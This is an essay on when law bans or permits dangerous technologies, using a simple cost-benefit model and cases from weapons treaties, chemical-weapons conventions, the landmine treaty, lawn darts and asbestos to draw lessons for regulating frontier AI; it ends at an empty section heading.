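# Banning or permitting dangerous technologies: the legal record and what it implies for frontier AI

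## Bans, moratoria and permits: what the law can choose between

A government that considers a technology dangerous has two broad choices. It can ban the technology, forbidding people to make, hold, transfer or use it whatever safeguards they offer. Or it can set up a permit-and-mitigate regime, which allows the technology if makers and users reduce its risks, for instance by passing tests, holding a licence or submitting to monitoring. States have faced this choice since at least 1868, when a group of them renounced explosive bullets. Legislators now face it over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day.

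How much damage a technology does is a poor guide to how the law treats it. The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids states to use a laser "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, but they may use a laser that kills. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group on science and security, says in its summary that the protocol does not restrict laser systems in combat. Most people would consider death worse than blindness, so severity alone cannot explain the difference.

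### The range of legal tools

Liability is the mildest tool. Anyone may go ahead, but a court makes the responsible party pay if someone gets hurt. Disclosure rules are slightly stricter. The European Union, for example, requires labels on food that contains genetically modified organisms. Standards set a limit or a level of performance, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) tolerance levels for hormones in beef. Licensing bars anyone from proceeding until a regulator agrees. A moratorium is a ban meant to last for a set time or until stated conditions are met, and a ban without such a term is the most severe option.

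Margot Kaminski points out in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that US drug approval and nuclear reactor certification both start from a ban on general use, which the regulator lifts for each product it judges safe enough. Licensing therefore differs from an outright ban in that evidence of safety can change the regulator's decision. Kaminski also describes a lighter arrangement, the regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a new technology under supervision while the regulator refrains from enforcement.

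Packin and Jabotinsky, in *Blacklisting or Banning Technologies That Scare Us* (2024), recount that Italy's government banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns in 2023 and lifted the ban a few weeks later, so in practice it worked as a moratorium. In the United States, "moratorium" has also had nearly the opposite meaning in the AI debate. The "AI moratorium" that Herbosch analyses in *Beyond the False Dichotomy* (2026) was a proposal to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The House of Representatives passed it in May 2025, and the Senate struck it out by 99 votes to 1 that July.

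A rule of any severity must also apply to one or more stages of a technology's life: research, production, possession, transfer or use. The blinding laser protocol covers use and transfer, so a state can design and store such a laser without breaking it. Rules on use suit dual-use technologies, those with both harmful and legitimate uses, because they leave legitimate work alone. But the dangerous object already exists when someone decides to break the rule. A rule on research or production can prevent the object from being made, but it also restricts people who meant no harm.

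Pure bans and pure permit regimes are both uncommon. Most bans exempt some uses, often only with prior approval. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in effect since 2018, forbids fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, but allows exceptions with safeguards. Permit regimes usually forbid some acts outright. US food law lets companies use additives, but the Delaney Clause of 1958 in effect banned any additive that research showed might cause cancer. A 2021 Washington State bill would have let public agencies use automated decision systems after an official approved a report on each system's risks. It would also have prohibited agencies from letting such a system make the final decision to fire a weapon, regardless of the report.

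### A simple model of the choice

A few lines of arithmetic show what a lawmaker has to estimate. The model is an illustration and its numbers are invented.

Let h be the expected harm from the technology without any rules, and B the benefit it brings over and above any substitute, that is, any other way to get most of the same benefit. Safeguards cost C and remove a share m of the harm, which leaves a residual risk of (1 − m)h. A ban costs E to enforce and gives up B. It also suffers from leakage, L, the share of the harm that continues because of evasion, countries that never joined or weak enforcement. Permitting the technology is then worth B − C − (1 − m)h, and banning it is worth −E − Lh. A ban is better when

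(1 − m − L)h > B − C + E.

On the left is the harm that a ban prevents and safeguards would not. On the right is the net benefit that the ban gives up, plus the cost of enforcing it. Take h = 100, B = 40, C = 5 and E = 5, and change only how well the safeguards and the ban work:

| | Strong safeguards, leaky ban | Weak safeguards, tighter ban |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harm safeguards remove (m) | 0.9 | 0.2 |
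| Leakage under a ban (L) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Value of permitting | 40 − 5 − 10 = 25 | 40 − 5 − 80 = −45 |
| Value of banning | −5 − 20 = −25 | −5 − 10 = −15 |
| (1 − m − L)h against B − C + E | −10 against 40 | 70 against 40 |
| Better choice | Permit | Ban |

The technology is equally dangerous in both columns. In the left-hand column, increasing h only makes the ban worse relative to safeguards, because the ban lets through 20% of the harm and the safeguards only 10%. So to make the case for a ban, an advocate has to show that a technology could do terrible things, that safeguards would fail, and that a ban would mostly hold. With leakage at 0.1 and the other numbers as above, the ban is better only if safeguards remove less than half of the harm.

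Leakage can be high when the restricted technology is software. In August 2022 the US Treasury blacklisted Tornado Cash, a service that hides the trail of cryptocurrency payments, which barred Americans from using it. Packin and Jabotinsky treat blacklisting, which targets particular people, firms or countries, as a separate tool from banning, but the enforcement problem is the same. According to a report they quote, the code processed more than $2 million the day after the sanctions, because it ran without any company that the Treasury could shut down.

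Because of leakage, why lawmakers chose a ban is also a separate question from whether the ban held, though people tend to confuse the two. A legislature chooses based on its estimates of m and L, and whether people then obey the ban doesn't show how good its reasons were.

### What the model omits

In the model, the lawmaker decides once, using known numbers. Real lawmakers can wait and learn, and some of their mistakes are permanent. Suppose, with the same invented figures and leakage of 0.1, that nobody knows whether safeguards will remove 90% of the harm or 20%, and that the two are equally likely. Permitting at once is worth −10 on average, and a permanent ban is worth −15. A moratorium that settled the question would let the lawmaker permit in the good case (25) and ban in the bad one (−15). That averages 5, which is 15 better than permitting at once, so the moratorium is worthwhile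 if the delay itself loses less than 15. This reasoning assumes that permitting the technology is hard to reverse. If the government could withdraw permission before much harm occurred, it could allow the technology, watch what happened, and learn most of the same things without waiting.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, made this the basis of his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. It holds that when a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or how likely it is, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. Deciding what counts as irreversible is hard, because time runs one way and every loss is in a sense permanent. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein 2010) separates two meanings: the loss of flexibility, which the arithmetic above captures, and the loss of something unique, such as a species, which a figure for h captures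 badly if at all.

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) cites White House guidance, in effect until 2023, that let agencies defer a decision while they gathered data but warned that delay also has disadvantages. Sunstein adds that an agency usually cannot calculate whether delay is worthwhile, because it lacks the information it would be waiting to gather.

The model is also hard to apply to catastrophes, because h is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, and there may be no defensible probability for a new technology's harms. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. A regulator can sometimes decide without probabilities. In one of Sunstein's examples, a technology has costs of $500 million and benefits somewhere between $600 million and $500 billion. Banning it would be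 a mistake wherever in that range the benefits fall. If costs and benefits could each lie anywhere between zero and $900 billion, comparing the ranges gives no answer.

Some writers turn to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher John Rawls thought the rule sensible when three conditions all hold: probabilities are unavailable, the chooser cares very little about gains above what the safe option guarantees, and the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. Stephen Gardiner built a version of the precautionary principle on those conditions and added that the feared outcome must be realistic. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, applies maximin to AI and calls AI a prime example of a technology that warrants this kind of precaution.

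Sunstein accepts that maximin can be rational and rejects the common complaint that it assumes infinite fear of risk. His objection concerns the condition that the decision-maker care little about the gains given up. He argues that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, so nobody can claim to meet that condition. He proposes that regulators ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they lose by avoiding it. Suppose that allowing a technology could bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst, compared with banning it. Maximin requires a ban, and Sunstein thinks a regulator could reasonably refuse. He also observes that nuclear power and genetically modified crops, which earlier writers chose as model cases for maximin, now look badly dated as examples.

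His objection is strongest against a ban on AI as a whole. It is much weaker against a ban on one dangerous capability that few people would miss, because Rawls's condition about gains could well hold in that case.

Kaminski makes a more basic complaint, which applies to the model itself. She argues that risk regulation, meaning laws that measure and reduce a technology's risks, typically assumes that people will adopt the technology despite its harms. She calls this approach "techno-correctionist", a word she borrows from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin, because regulators repair a technology without first asking whether anyone should use it. The approach also favours harms that officials can count. They can measure the share of a toxic chemical that a filter removes but not an insult to someone's dignity, so an analyst who needs a value for h will be tempted to leave the insult out.

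Kaminski compared five AI laws, proposals and guidelines from Europe and the United States. At most three contemplated banning any use of AI, and none set up a true licensing system. Most relied on impact assessments, in which a company examines the risks of its own system and writes down what it will do about them. In a shorter paper, *The Developing Law of AI* (2023), Kaminski calls choosing risk regulation a significant normative decision, because it settles in advance that societies will develop and use AI.

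Kaminski does not want to abolish risk regulation and allows that it may suit AI reasonably well. Herbosch is more hopeful, arguing that narrow duties, such as keeping good documentation and making clear who is accountable, can achieve most of the available safety with little harm to innovation. In the model's terms, this argument assumes a high m and a low C. That assumption is hard to check for the most general AI models. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that foundation models, the large models on which developers build many different products, are poor candidates for sandboxes because they have so many possible uses that nobody can credibly identify the losses from misjudging them.

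### Eight questions for comparing cases

The model and its gaps suggest eight questions to ask about any dangerous technology. The questions overlap with the lists of factors that scholars of weapons bans have published.

1. How severe is the harm, and can anyone reverse it? A severe harm that societies can repair leaves room for trial and error.
2. Can safeguards work? This is m in the model. The answer may change as engineers learn more, which is one reason to prefer a moratorium to a permanent ban.
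3. Do substitutes exist? If another product supplies three-quarters of the benefit, B falls from 40 to 10 and the case for a ban becomes much easier to make.
4. Is the boundary clear? Lawmakers need a definition that catches the dangerous thing and spares its harmless relatives. The laser protocol looks to what a weapon's designers meant it to do.
5. Is the technology already entrenched? Once firms, armies or patients depend on it, a ban takes away something they have, and they will fight to keep it.
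6. Can anyone detect violations? A factory is easier to find than a file on a computer. Poor detection raises both E and L.
7. Do people object on moral or rights grounds? Such objections can support a ban even where the arithmetic favours a permit. Governments have less elevated motives as well, and Packin and Jabotinsky list the protection of domestic industry alongside security, privacy and ethics.
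8. How many actors can build it? A ban on something that only three states can make needs three governments to comply. If any competent laboratory can make it, one defector may be enough to undo the ban.

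## Weapons bans from explosive bullets to landmines, 1868 to 1997

In 1863 the Russian army developed a rifle bullet that exploded when it hit something hard, so that soldiers could blow up ammunition wagons from a distance. In 1867 it altered the bullet to explode on soft targets too, according to lagen.nu's *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*, an entry in a Swedish legal database. The new version would explode inside a soldier's body. Tsar Alexander II asked other governments to renounce it, and in 1868 delegates from sixteen states met in St Petersburg and agreed on the first weapons treaty of the modern era.

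The *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles* argues in its preamble that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that disabling as many men as possible is enough to do that. It concludes that weapons that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men, or render their death inevitable" go beyond this aim, so using them is contrary to the laws of humanity. The parties therefore agreed not to use, in wars among themselves, any projectile under 400 grams that was explosive or carried a detonating or inflammable substance.

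Trobec (2026), in *Old Laws, New Bullets*, calls the 400-gram limit an arbitrary line between rifle and artillery ammunition. Exploding artillery shells mangled people at least as badly as explosive bullets did. But one shell could disable many men, while an explosive rifle bullet disabled only one, which an ordinary bullet already did. The legal scholars Robert Kolb and Momchil Milanov, quoted by Trobec, call this the "cold rationale" of the ban. In the model above, B was close to zero because every army already had a nearly perfect substitute, and a ban can then be worthwhile even if h is modest.

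The delegates were much less willing to restrict weapons they might need. Prussia had proposed a wider discussion of military technology, but Britain and France resisted a broad rule. The British argued that regulation would hold back weapons development and that nobody should restrict inventions that did not yet exist. Some historians point out that Britain had the smallest army of the great powers and relied on better technology to compensate. Russia, for its part, feared the cost of an arms race. The treaty also stopped applying as soon as a state outside it joined the war, so no party risked being the only one to comply.

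Armies did not keep to the ban as written. Small explosive rounds could do things against aircraft and lightly armoured vehicles that solid bullets could not, so armies adopted 20 mm cannon shells and 40 mm grenades that weigh less than the treaty's 400-gram threshold. Few governments protested. Lawyers now generally read the rule as covering only explosive bullets meant for use against people. Trobec argues that this reading keeps the core of the ban, because the delegates objected to hitting a man with a bullet and then exploding it inside him. That seems right about the delegates' purpose, though it also means that the threshold, the one precise number in the treaty, was the part that failed.

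### Expanding bullets, gas and balloons

The first Hague Peace Conference, which met in 1899 at the invitation of Tsar Nicholas II, produced three declarations on weapons. One forbade bullets that expand or flatten easily in the human body. Such bullets make larger wounds than bullets with a full metal jacket, which tend to pass straight through.

Sweden had already proposed a ban on expanding bullets at a conference in Brussels in 1874. Armies then used soft lead bullets, which expanded anyway, and the proposal failed because switching to harder metal would have been prohibitively expensive. Smokeless powder later fired bullets with so much force that they needed a hard jacket, so armies changed their ammunition for reasons unrelated to reducing suffering. As Trobec recounts, this change made a ban possible. Lead bullets had caused just as much suffering in 1874, but by 1899 most armies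 had already bought the substitute.

Britain opposed the ban on expanding bullets. Its troops in India had found that the new jacketed bullet did not reliably stop a charging man, and in 1895 the arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, began making a version that expanded. *Against the laws of humanity* (Chas, 2026) describes how the British delegate, Sir John Ardagh, caused general consternation by defending it as necessary against "savage races". Ardagh also had a better argument about the evidence, which came mainly from the German surgeon Paul von Bruns, who had fired expanding bullets into animal carcasses. British critics replied that Bruns had used a different bullet from theirs. The American delegate, Captain William Crozier, complained that the conference was condemning the British bullet without proof. Only Britain and the United States voted against the ban.

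Britain nevertheless went back to ordinary bullets for the Boer War, which began later that year, and joined the declaration in 1907. Chas attributes much of this to public outrage, which made the bullet a symbol of barbarism. The ban later became customary law, which binds states that never signed, and the statute of the International Criminal Court makes using such bullets a war crime. The United States still disagrees. Under its military manual, expanding bullets are unlawful only if they are calculated to cause superfluous injury. Police forces routinely use them, partly because a bullet that stays in its target is less likely to hit a bystander.

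The ban also did not cover some weapons that were arguably as cruel. Germany later adopted a pointed, fully jacketed bullet that the declaration did not prohibit, though it tended to tumble inside the body and cause terrible wounds. A rule about a bullet's construction is easy to check, but it does not cover other designs that cause the same kind of wound.

The second declaration showed the same weakness on a larger scale. In the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, states agreed not to use projectiles "the sole object of which" was to spread poisonous gas. At Ypres in April 1915, German troops used no projectiles to spread chlorine. They released it from cylinders and let the wind carry it to the French lines. Both sides were soon firing gas shells as well. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed the gap by banning the use of poisonous gas in war, whatever the means of delivery.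 It also banned the use of bacteriological weapons. States remained free to make and store both, and many parties reserved the right to reply in kind.

The third declaration was a five-year moratorium on dropping projectiles or explosives from balloons or "by other similar new methods". In 1899 nobody could aim a bomb from a balloon, so states gave up little by agreeing. When the conference met again in 1907, airships and aeroplanes were flying, and Germany, France, Russia, Italy and Japan declined to renew it. Italian airmen dropped bombs in Libya four years later.

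### Submarines and bombing

Governments kept trying to restrict air attack after the First World War. A commission of jurists drafted rules in 1922 and 1923 that would have confined bombing to military targets, but states never adopted them as a treaty. Delegates to the disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in 1932 discussed abolishing bombers. Britain wanted an exemption for policing remote parts of its empire, and nobody had a convincing way to stop a government from converting airliners into bombers. The talks collapsed, and bombing killed several hundred thousand civilians in Germany and Japan during the Second World War.

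The submarine had a similar history. Russia proposed a ban in 1899 and Britain did in 1922, but both proposals failed. Britain had the most to gain from abolition because it had the largest surface fleet and depended on imported food. Weaker navies had no substitute for the submarine, which was their best way to cut off a stronger naval power's supplies.

States restricted how submarines could be used instead of banning them. Under the London Protocol of 1936, a submarine could not normally sink a merchant ship until it had put the passengers and crew in a place of safety. But submarines were too small to take on a ship's crew and were safe only while hidden. A captain who obeyed the rule had to surface, reveal his position and face a merchant ship that might be armed. Germany accepted the protocol but abandoned it early in the Second World War. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine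 warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Two differences explain most of the contrast with the expanding bullet. Submarines and bombers could decide a war, while the bullet mattered mainly to one colonial power. A state could also comply with the bullet ban by issuing a cartridge it already made, but to follow the submarine rule, submarine crews had to give up the concealment that kept them alive. Scholars have since tested both factors on larger sets of weapons bans.

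Every major army found gas useful enough to adopt in the First World War, yet the same powers had stocks of it in the Second and mostly did not use them on the battlefields of Europe. Each side expected the other to retaliate, and gas was awkward for armies on the move. The ban did little to protect countries that could not retaliate. Italy used gas in Ethiopia, and Japan used it in China. The threat of retaliation therefore probably did more than the law to prevent the use of gas in Europe.

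### Banning a purpose instead of a substance

A government can ban explosive bullets without closing any factories that civilians need, but it cannot do the same with dangerous microbes or chlorine, because vaccine makers grow the microbes and water companies use chlorine to make water safe to drink. A treaty that banned such materials outright would do enormous harm, and a chemist could get around a treaty that banned only a list of known weapons by inventing a new one.

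The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 solves this with a rule, known as the general purpose criterion, that bans a material according to why someone holds it. States may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The convention also bans all equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 applies the same criterion to toxic chemicals and their precursors, the ingredients used to make them. A toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and domestic law enforcement.

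Phosgene shows how the rule works. It was one of the deadliest gases of the First World War, and manufacturers now use it in huge amounts to make plastics and the ingredients of polyurethane foam.

- A factory produces 10,000 tonnes of phosgene a year and turns all of it into foam ingredients on the same site. The purpose is industrial and the quantity matches the output of foam, so the phosgene is lawful.
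- The same factory diverts five tonnes for the army to load into shells. Those five tonnes are now a chemical weapon, although they are chemically identical to the rest and nobody has fired a shell. The shells are illegal too.
- A company has 200 tonnes in storage, no customers and no plant that could use it. It says that the phosgene is for industry. The stated purpose is allowed, but the quantity is inconsistent with it, and the company's government would have trouble explaining the stock to an inspector.

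Inspectors cannot observe intentions, so in practice they rely on quantities, equipment and paperwork. A criterion based on intent works best where civilian and military activity look different from the outside.

The great advantage of defining chemical weapons by their purpose, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, is that the definition doesn't go out of date. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. No Novichok was on the treaty's lists until parties added them in 2019, but using one as a weapon was already illegal. Chlorine has never been on the lists, but it became a chemical weapon when, according to international investigators, the Syrian air force dropped cylinders of it on the town of Douma in 2018.

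### One treaty with inspectors and one without

The two conventions define what they ban in much the same way but differ completely in how anyone checks compliance.

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Annual reports, which the treaty text does not require and many states omit | Compulsory, covering weapons, former weapons plants and many civilian plants |
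| Routine inspections | None | Yes, at military and industrial sites |
| Suspected violations | A state can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries hold a veto | A state can demand a short-notice inspection, though none ever has |
| Standing organisation | A small support unit | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, with its own inspectors |

The chemical treaty sorts chemicals into three schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors may visit. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with almost no civilian use, such as sarin, and a state may hold at most one tonne of them in total, for research, medicine or protection. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some commercial use. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene. Governments must declare any plant that produces more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical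 a year, and inspectors may visit those that produce more than 200 tonnes. The general purpose criterion, not the schedules, determines what is illegal. The treaty therefore bans weapons and applies something like a permit-and-mitigate regime only to the chemical industry.

The lack of inspections in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention seemed tolerable at the time because countries appeared to have little to gain from cheating. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers doubted the military value of weapons that act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the army that uses them.

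The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and was one of its three official keepers, but soon afterwards it built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and had plants able to make anthrax by the tonne, far more than vaccine research could justify. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The scale of the programme emerged only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

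Inspectors might not have caught all of this. An army needs tonnes of chemical weapons for them to be useful, but someone with a small vial of bacteria can regrow a stock in the kind of fermenter vaccine makers use. Negotiators spent six years on an inspection protocol for the biological treaty, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that it would fail to catch cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. That objection has some merit, but routine visits could have made a programme as large as Biopreparat harder to hide.

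The Chemical Weapons Convention has a much better record. By July 2023 its parties had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. But Syria continued to use chemical weapons after joining in 2013. Inspectors can measure the stockpiles that governments show them, but most violations involve weapons that governments hide.

### The landmine treaty

An antipersonnel mine explodes when someone steps on it, whether that person is a soldier or a child, and it remains dangerous after the war ends. States first tried to regulate how mines were used, with a 1980 protocol that restricted where armies could lay them and a stricter version in 1996. Campaigners thought these rules were inadequate, and in 1997 a group of governments agreed to ban antipersonnel mines.

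The Mine Ban Treaty, or Ottawa Convention, bans its parties from making, using, storing or transferring antipersonnel mines. It does not cover anti-vehicle mines, as Delval and Rogers point out in *Legality and Reality* (2025), and it lets states keep some antipersonnel mines for training. By late 2025, the treaty had 166 parties. Of these, 94 had destroyed more than 55 million mines in total, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), a summary of its annual survey. Landmine Monitor's press release reported that 31 parties had finished clearing antipersonnel mines from their territory.

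The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, arguing that it needed mines in Korea, but it still changed its behaviour. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the country produced no new mines, used them only once after the treaty took effect, in Afghanistan in 2002, and paid for more mine clearance than anyone else. This restraint has since weakened. President Biden sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in 2024, and in December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy allowing American forces to use them anywhere.

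Casualties, however, have risen. Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10% more than the year before and the most since 2020, according to the mine-clearance charity MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). This total is a poor measure of the ban because it includes casualties from shells, old mines and devices that armed groups make themselves. Myanmar, which never joined the ban, had 1,891 of the casualties, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Casualties from factory-made antipersonnel mines are a better measure. Landmine Monitor counted 1,540 of these in 2024, three times as many as in 2020 and the most since 2011.

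Five countries then left the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania ceased to be bound on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. No humanitarian disarmament treaty had lost so many members before. Lebanon joined in the meantime, leaving 162 parties.

Their governments all pointed to Russia, which is outside the treaty and has used mines extensively in Ukraine. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states declared that their security situation "has fundamentally deteriorated" since they joined, according to Semafor's *Poland and Baltic nations to quit landmine treaty over Russia threat* (2025). JURIST's *Poland, Baltic states recommend withdrawing from Ottawa Convention over security concerns* (2025) quotes them as wanting to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's defence minister, Antti Häkkänen,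 told Reuters that his government had studied how Russia fought in Ukraine, and that Russia's mass use of infantry made antipersonnel mines worth reconsidering, according to South Asia Times' *Poland and Baltic States to Dump Landmines Treaty Citing Russian Threat*. Lithuania's minister spoke of deterrence and defence.

These governments had raised their estimate of B, the military benefit they were giving up, though nobody had found a safer mine. They had joined the treaty between 2003 and about 2012, when a Russian invasion seemed remote. Critics dispute the new estimate. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) calls the risk to civilians unnecessary, and at the parties' meeting in December 2025 some delegations denied that mines have any military value that could outweigh the harm.

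The treaty's terms also encouraged states to leave early. The declaration of 1868 lapsed when a non-party joined a war, but the Mine Ban Treaty binds its members whoever they are fighting. A state may withdraw on six months' notice, but the withdrawal cannot take effect while that state is at war, so a government that fears an invasion has to leave before it happens. Ukraine had not left when Russia invaded. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty does not allow, and the other parties rejected the move.

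Countries that had destroyed their old stocks of landmines could replace them, because mines are cheap and simple to make. Brussels Signal (2025) reported that Lithuania planned to start producing them in early 2026 in cooperation with Finland. By November 2026, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026), Poland and Finland were planning to make millions of mines.

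## Product and chemical laws that say when to ban, from 1972

A weapons treaty usually bans a weapon that its negotiators already have in mind. In the 1970s the US Congress passed several laws that instead give a regulator standing power to ban products and list what it must establish first. These conditions are unusually direct evidence of what lawmakers think justifies a ban.

### Three statutory tests

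The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 created the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods. To ban a product under the U.S. Code's *Banned hazardous products* section, the commission must find that it presents "an unreasonable risk of injury" and that "no feasible consumer product safety standard" would adequately protect the public. A standard can require printed warnings or a certain performance, such as a lawnmower blade that stops when the user lets go of the handle. In the first section's model, the commission must show that m, the share of harm that safeguards remove, is too low. Whether a risk is "unreasonable" also depends on the product's benefit. Kitchen knives injure many more people than lawn darts ever did, but cooks need knives, and a knife has to cut to be useful.

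Section 516 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act gave the FDA a similar power over medical devices in 1976. Under the U.S. Code's *Banned devices* section, the FDA may ban a device that substantially deceives people or presents "an unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury". If a new label could solve the problem, the agency must first notify the manufacturer in writing. According to the FDA's *Medical Device Bans*, any proposal for a ban must include a finding that labelling cannot correct or eliminate the risk.

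The FDA has rarely used this power. In 1983 it banned artificial hair fibres that clinics implanted in bald men's scalps, where they caused infections. In 2016 it banned powdered medical gloves, because the powder can inflame wounds and airways. Hospitals could already buy powder-free gloves at a similar price, and a warning on the box does little to protect patients during surgery.

In 2020 the FDA banned electric shock devices used to stop people from injuring themselves or attacking others, but not shock devices for other purposes, such as giving up smoking. The only user of the banned devices, a Massachusetts school called the Judge Rotenberg Educational Center, sued. The court ruled for the school in 2021, with Judge Sentelle in the majority and Judge Srinivasan dissenting. According to the Food and Drug Law Institute's summary, *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center v. U.S. Food* (2022),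 the court held that the FDA could not ban a device for only one use, because this would interfere with doctors' authority to prescribe a legally marketed device. In December 2022 Congress added the words "for one or more intended uses" to section 516. The FDA can now ban a device for some purposes and not others, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with phosgene.

The third law is the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. Section 6 requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to act against any chemical that presents an "unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment", with remedies ranging from a total ban to labels. The original text also required the EPA to use "the least burdensome requirements" that would protect people adequately.

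Under all three laws, as Congress first wrote them, a regulator had to justify a ban by identifying the danger and explaining why a milder measure would fail.

### Lawn darts

A lawn dart is about a foot long, with plastic fins and a weighted metal tip. Players throw it underarm to stick in the ground inside a plastic ring. In 1970 the FDA, which regulated toys at the time, banned lawn darts as toys but let companies keep selling them as a game for adults. The packaging had to warn that the darts could kill, and shops could not stock them in toy departments.

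These safeguards worked only if shops obeyed the rules and adults kept the darts away from children. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which took over from the FDA, later estimated that lawn darts had sent about 6,100 people to emergency rooms in eight years. Around four-fifths were 15 or younger. In April 1987 a dart killed seven-year-old Michelle Snow in her family's garden in Riverside, California. Her father, David Snow, who had bought the darts as part of a set of games because he wanted the volleyball equipment, began campaigning for a ban. The commission then checked on sellers and found that many were ignoring the conditions.

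A stricter standard was hard to design. Small children cannot read warnings, and the heavy, narrow tip that makes the dart stick in the ground can also pierce a skull. A safe tip would not have stuck in the ground. The commission concluded that no feasible standard would work, and its ban on sales took effect in December 1988.

The commission knew of only three deaths from lawn darts, all of children. The expected harm was therefore small compared with the other cases in this history, but the benefit of the darts was smaller still, since families could play horseshoes instead. The ban covers darts with long tips that land point first. Manufacturers still sell versions with blunt, weighted ends, and indoor darts remain legal.

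The ban did not remove the sets that people already owned. In 1997, after a dart pierced the skull of a seven-year-old in Indiana, the commission repeated its warning and asked owners to destroy their darts. This kind of gap in a ban shrinks on its own as old sets rust or people throw them away.

### Asbestos in court

Asbestos is a fire-resistant, fibrous mineral that manufacturers used in insulation, cement pipe, roofing and brake linings. People who breathe the fibres can develop lung cancer or mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen, often decades later. The EPA began work on a rule in 1979. A panel it appointed reviewed more than a hundred studies, and the agency concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. In July 1989 it banned most asbestos products in three stages. It estimated that the ban would save 148 or 202 lives, depending on whether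 it discounted future benefits, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, or about $2 million to $5.5 million per life.

Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down most of the ban. Judge Smith (1991), in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, accepted that asbestos was toxic and that the EPA could regulate it across many industries at once. He objected mainly that the agency had compared a world without asbestos only with a world with no further regulation, and had declined to calculate how many lives tighter workplace controls would save. In the model's terms, the EPA had treated m as zero without checking. Smith held that the EPA had to start with the mildest remedy, work out the costs and benefits of each one, and adopt a ban only if everything milder was inadequate. Otherwise, he reasoned, the EPA could ban almost anything, since the world would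 be at least a little safer without most products.

Smith also objected to the EPA's calculations. The average cost per life saved hid large differences between products. Banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives for $128 million to $227 million, or roughly $43 million to $76 million each. The EPA replied that it had counted only thirteen years of benefits and that the ban would save more people later. Smith refused to let the agency justify costs of any size by pointing to lives it had not counted. He was right that it should have counted them. But as he recognized, the short period also understated the benefits, because a twenty-year-old starting work would still be at risk more than thirty years after the EPA stopped counting.

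The other large problem was how the EPA had handled substitutes. It had banned some products that had no substitute yet, on the theory that a ban would push companies to invent one. Smith agreed that this can happen, but said the agency needed a stronger case when no substitute existed. The EPA offered waivers to companies that found none, but this did not satisfy him because each company would have to prove it deserved a waiver. Where substitutes did exist, the agency had refused to assess their dangers, although some were known carcinogens, so it could not show that workers would end up safer.

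Comparing a ban with good safeguards is sensible, and the model requires it too. The problem was how much proof the court required. The EPA spent ten years on one of the world's best-documented carcinogens and still fell short. Only parts of its rule survived, mainly a ban on new uses and on a few kinds of paper and felt. Rothschild (2024) writes that the act was long considered a dead letter after this defeat, and that the EPA stopped using it to seek bans on chemicals.

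Americans mostly stopped using asbestos anyway. Consumption fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to under 1,000 tonnes a year by the late 2010s. Workplace limits and liability, the mildest tool described in the first section, both contributed. The same appeals court had opened the way for modern asbestos lawsuits in 1973, when it ruled for Clarence Borel, a sick insulation worker. But liability removes a carcinogen slowly, because people have to fall ill before they can sue.

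### The second asbestos ban

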